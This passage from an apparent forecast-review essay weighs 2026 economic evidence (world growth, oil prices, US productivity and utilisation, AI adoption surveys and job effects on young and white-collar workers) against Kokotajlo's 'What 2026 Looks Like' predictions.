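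It is still a contribution, so the stronger claim that Kokotajlo recalled in his 2026 interview is wrong, but the claim he published is consistent with it. These calculations also cover only the construction boom, not the products themselves. *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (Shalal and Wee, 2026) reports that Georgieva, the head of the IMF, credits investment in AI infrastructure with keeping world growth at around 3%. The effect could still be small, since growth without the boom might have been 2.8% or 2.9%.

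### Whether other shocks are hiding an acceleration

The rise in oil prices is the shock most likely to be hiding a large benefit from AI. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41% more than in 2025.

The IMF estimated that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth by 0.9 points in 2026 if nobody had adapted. Gulf producers found other routes, producers elsewhere pumped more, and countries ran down their stocks, which reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Adding those 0.3 points back to the IMF's forecast gives growth of 3.4% for 2026. This is slightly less than in 2025 and below the pre-pandemic average, so the oil shock doesn't explain the lack of acceleration.

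Other forces have pushed growth up. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient* lists AI investment alongside quick adjustment in energy markets, government support and better economic policy in many developing countries. In the United States, the IMF credits consumer spending and fiscal policy as well as technology. The federal deficit, at around 6% of GDP, is unusually large for an economy near full employment. A large deficit raises growth only while it is getting larger, but it helps keep demand high. An upturn in government spending was one reason for the strong third quarter. Some of this support is temporary. The OECD warned that households have been drawing on their savings and that energy stocks are now low.

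### The comparison with the Internet

Kokotajlo wrote that growth does not accelerate in his story, "just like how the Internet didn't accelerate world GDP growth". Taken literally, the comparison is doubtful, because world growth on the IMF's weights rose from an average of about 3.1% a year in the 1990s to about 3.9% in the 2000s, even though the 2000s ended in a financial crisis.

The Internet was probably not the main cause. China and India were growing very fast and becoming a larger part of the world economy, and their demand for raw materials enriched exporting countries. At market exchange rates, which give China and India less weight, the averages are about 2.8% and 3.0%, so world growth on that measure shows little sign of an Internet boom.

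The comparison works much less well for the United States. Labour productivity there had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. It grew by nearly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, then slowed again. Economists attribute much of the surge to information technology, of which the Internet was only one part. Computer and chip makers became far more efficient, and then retailers, wholesalers and banks reorganised their work around the new equipment. GDP growth rose by less than productivity growth, from about 2.9% to 3.4% a year, because hours worked grew more slowly than before.

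The United States then produced about 30% of world output at market prices, so half a point of extra American growth added about 0.15 points to world growth. That is about the same as the estimate for today's AI boom. A technology can therefore transform the leading economy's productivity for a decade and barely change world GDP growth, the measure Kokotajlo chose.

The surge of the 1990s is also a tougher comparison for AI, because US GDP grew by more than 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000. Growth has not reached 3% in any full year since ChatGPT came out, and forecasts for 2026 are also below 3%. But the American workforce is growing more slowly now than in the 1990s, because the population is ageing and immigration is lower. When hours worked grow more slowly, output per hour can grow faster without any change in GDP growth.

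## Productivity and jobs

Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since 2023 than in the years before. That could be an early sign that AI is making firms more efficient, but firms can also raise output per hour in other ways.

### Output per hour

Output per hour rises whenever output grows faster than hours, whatever the cause. Suppose ten people in an insurance office process 1,000 claims a week. If the firm cuts one job and the other nine still process 1,000, output per hour rises by 11%. AI may have taken over the tenth person's work, but the figure would be the same if that person had little to do, or if the others now work harder.

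| Growth, US business outside farming | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | – |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | – |

Growth in both total factor productivity and output per hour slowed in 2025, while AI use was spreading quickly. One year is weak evidence, but the slowdown counts against the view that AI is the main source of the productivity gains. The total factor productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page, and the 2026 figure comes from the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The output per hour figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CME Group, and the revised 2025 figure comes from Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

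In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. The bureau published that figure before GDP for the quarter was revised up, so it will probably end up higher. Because the two previous quarters were weak, the 2.1% rise over the whole year is a better guide.

### Better technology or busier workers

Total factor productivity also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder, which economists call higher "utilisation". Subtracting that effect leaves a rough estimate of improvements in technology and organisation.

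By this measure, productivity has hardly improved recently. In July 2026, *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that adjusted total factor productivity had grown by just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the source of the series, has since added another quarter, which shows that the adjusted measure fell by 0.42% over the year to mid-2026 while output per hour in the business sector rose by about 2.0%. Higher utilisation accounts for roughly 1.5 points of that rise, and more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce account for another 0.9.

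A negative number doesn't mean that technology got worse, because the San Francisco Fed has to estimate effort, which nobody observes directly. The adjusted measure swings widely, from growth at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to a decline at a rate of 2.19% three quarters later.

Longer averages are more reliable. According to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. The part due to better technology rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%, about a fifth of the pickup. Investment (including spending on data centres) and utilisation explain more than half of the pickup.

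If AI caused the entire rise in the technology component, it would be adding about 0.2 points a year. Its true contribution could be larger if other sources of progress slowed at the same time.

CSIS instead attributes the pickup to many firms reducing the surplus workforces they had kept in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted where the slowdown would occur.

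If that is right, the gains are temporary, because a firm can shed its surplus workers only once. But the comparison of productivity across industries stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover the much more capable AI systems that came later.

### The case that AI is already raising productivity

Some economists do see an effect on productivity. The economist Alex Imas keeps a running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* He first wrote that the gains found in experiments had not appeared in the national statistics, but in March 2026 he added that newly revised data showed signs of them.

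He cites, among others, Erik Brynjolfsson, who had argued in the *Financial Times* a month earlier that the take-off was now visible. Statisticians had just cut their count of American jobs by about 403,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, agreed in March, pointing out that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic.

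Later revisions removed part of this evidence. The estimate of GDP growth for that quarter is now 0.2%, although a government shutdown partly explains the low figure and business output still grew by about 2.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimate of productivity growth in the quarter from 2.8% to 1.8%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, Furman called the signs of AI productivity gains "debatable and not large".

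Even the lower job count may be partly a statistical error. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give to government surveys but leave them out of unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians use those reports to correct the survey. If the number of workers left out has grown, official figures understate growth in hours worked and overstate productivity growth.

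The industry data are also mixed. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster than it did before and much faster than in the rest of the economy. An early effect of AI should appear in this sector, because it includes software publishers and adopted AI quickly.

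Li, however, found that among the four sectors that use AI most (information, finance, education and professional services), only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth in 2024–2025 than in 2006–2019. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries account for most of the national gains. Productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption, but adoption explained little of the overall shift.

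The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that the pickup probably reflects forces that were at work before generative AI spread. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but think most of these are still to come.

### Wide but shallow use

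Most firms that use AI still use it lightly. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among typical American firms as "widespread but shallow". Imas summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which about 70% of firms use AI. The executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

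Other surveys give very different adoption rates, mainly because they count different things. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally and found that about 20% used AI in mid-2026, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the rate is higher in surveys that weight firms by employment. More than 40% of workers say they use it at work.

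Light use of generative AI limits its effect on national productivity, even when individual users save a lot of time. In a 2024 survey, workers who used it reported saving 5–6% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was about 1.4%. Turning all of that time into extra output would have produced a one-time productivity gain of 1.4%, but some workers probably took longer breaks instead.

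People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an experiment by the research group METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys of time saved.

Company accounts are a better check. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than their companies' revenue and headcount implied. The implied gains for 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, and the executives expected them to roughly double in 2026. Gains of that size would be useful but hard to detect in national figures, which are often revised by as much.

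### Total employment

"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that machines will take some people's jobs in a way "not that different" from earlier episodes of automation. In those episodes, some occupations shrank while total employment grew. The forecast would therefore be wrong if AI had displaced nobody or caused mass unemployment.

There is no mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). Economists called the jobs report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw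 surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

Weak hiring and low unemployment can coexist when fewer people are looking for work. Employers added an average of only 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July, yet unemployment had barely moved since late 2024. Li infers that labour demand and supply slowed together. Lower immigration and an ageing population probably slowed supply. This makes the unemployment rate a weak test of AI's effect, because the fall in supply could offset a fall in demand caused by AI.

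Comparing occupations avoids some of this. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. If AI were causing widespread layoffs, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison misses graduates who have never had one.

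Company announcements are also a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Many firms have blamed AI for layoffs, but some were cutting excess staff hired during the pandemic or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Human resources executives say the effect is clearer in the jobs they decide not to fill.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs to AI concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP, grouping workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. The latest version, from November 2025, uses data up to September 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 15–16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations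 held steady or grew.

The main objection is that the decline started too early. Imas cites work by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Graduates had also been entering these occupations at lower rates since the class of 2021. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, when many technology firms had more staff than they needed. The spread of remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, since they learn more slowly away from colleagues.

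Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. They also compared jobs within the same firm at the same time, so that a firm-wide hiring freeze would not distort the result. In that comparison, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

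That attributes much of the early decline to other causes, but it makes the rest of the argument more believable, because the AI of 2024 could do far more of a junior employee's work than the AI of 2022. The comparison within firms doesn't completely rule out over-hiring. If a company had hired too many developers, then stopped hiring them but kept hiring salespeople, the comparison would still attribute the difference to AI.

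Researchers using other data have found a similar pattern. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied the résumés of 62 million American workers and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer people. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Recent graduates are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp fall in their job prospects barely changes the national rate.

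### Danish records

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of AI chatbots on employment, even for beginners. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and workers who did not. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces did.

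Workers did use the tools, so non-use does not explain the lack of an effect. Where employers provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had tried the chatbot and 28% used it daily. Some took on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew faster.

The study's main weakness is that its records end in December 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks were in common use. The method could also miss a decline across a whole occupation, since that would hurt both users and non-users. The results are strong evidence against large early losses but provide little evidence about 2026.

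### Missing white-collar jobs

More recent American figures are less reassuring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

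The 1.5 million figure, about 1% of all American jobs, depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, but it is measured from shortly after a pandemic hiring boom, so it includes any correction to that boom. Lower immigration can't easily explain why white-collar jobs shrank while other jobs grew. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring could explain it, and their effects can't be distinguished from AI's in a national total.

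### Software developers

Kokotajlo wrote in a comment that he expected AI to create more programming jobs in the short term than it destroyed.

Total employment fits this so far. According to SIEPR's summary, *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper by Leland Crane and Paul Soto, indicates that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Online job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026, but they had fallen a long way from their 2022 peak, so some of that growth is recovery.

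Growth in the total number of coding jobs doesn't measure AI's effect. If coding jobs would have grown by 4% without AI and grew by 2% with it, AI destroyed more jobs than it created, even though there are more programmers than before. If high interest rates caused the slower growth, AI may have created jobs on balance. In a study by the payments company Ramp, employment rose by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, which looks more favourable to Kokotajlo. But growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so the growth may have come first.

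Kokotajlo's prediction that programming jobs would not collapse by 2026 has held up. It is unknown whether AI has created more of these jobs than it has destroyed, but for developers in their early twenties it has probably destroyed more since 2024.
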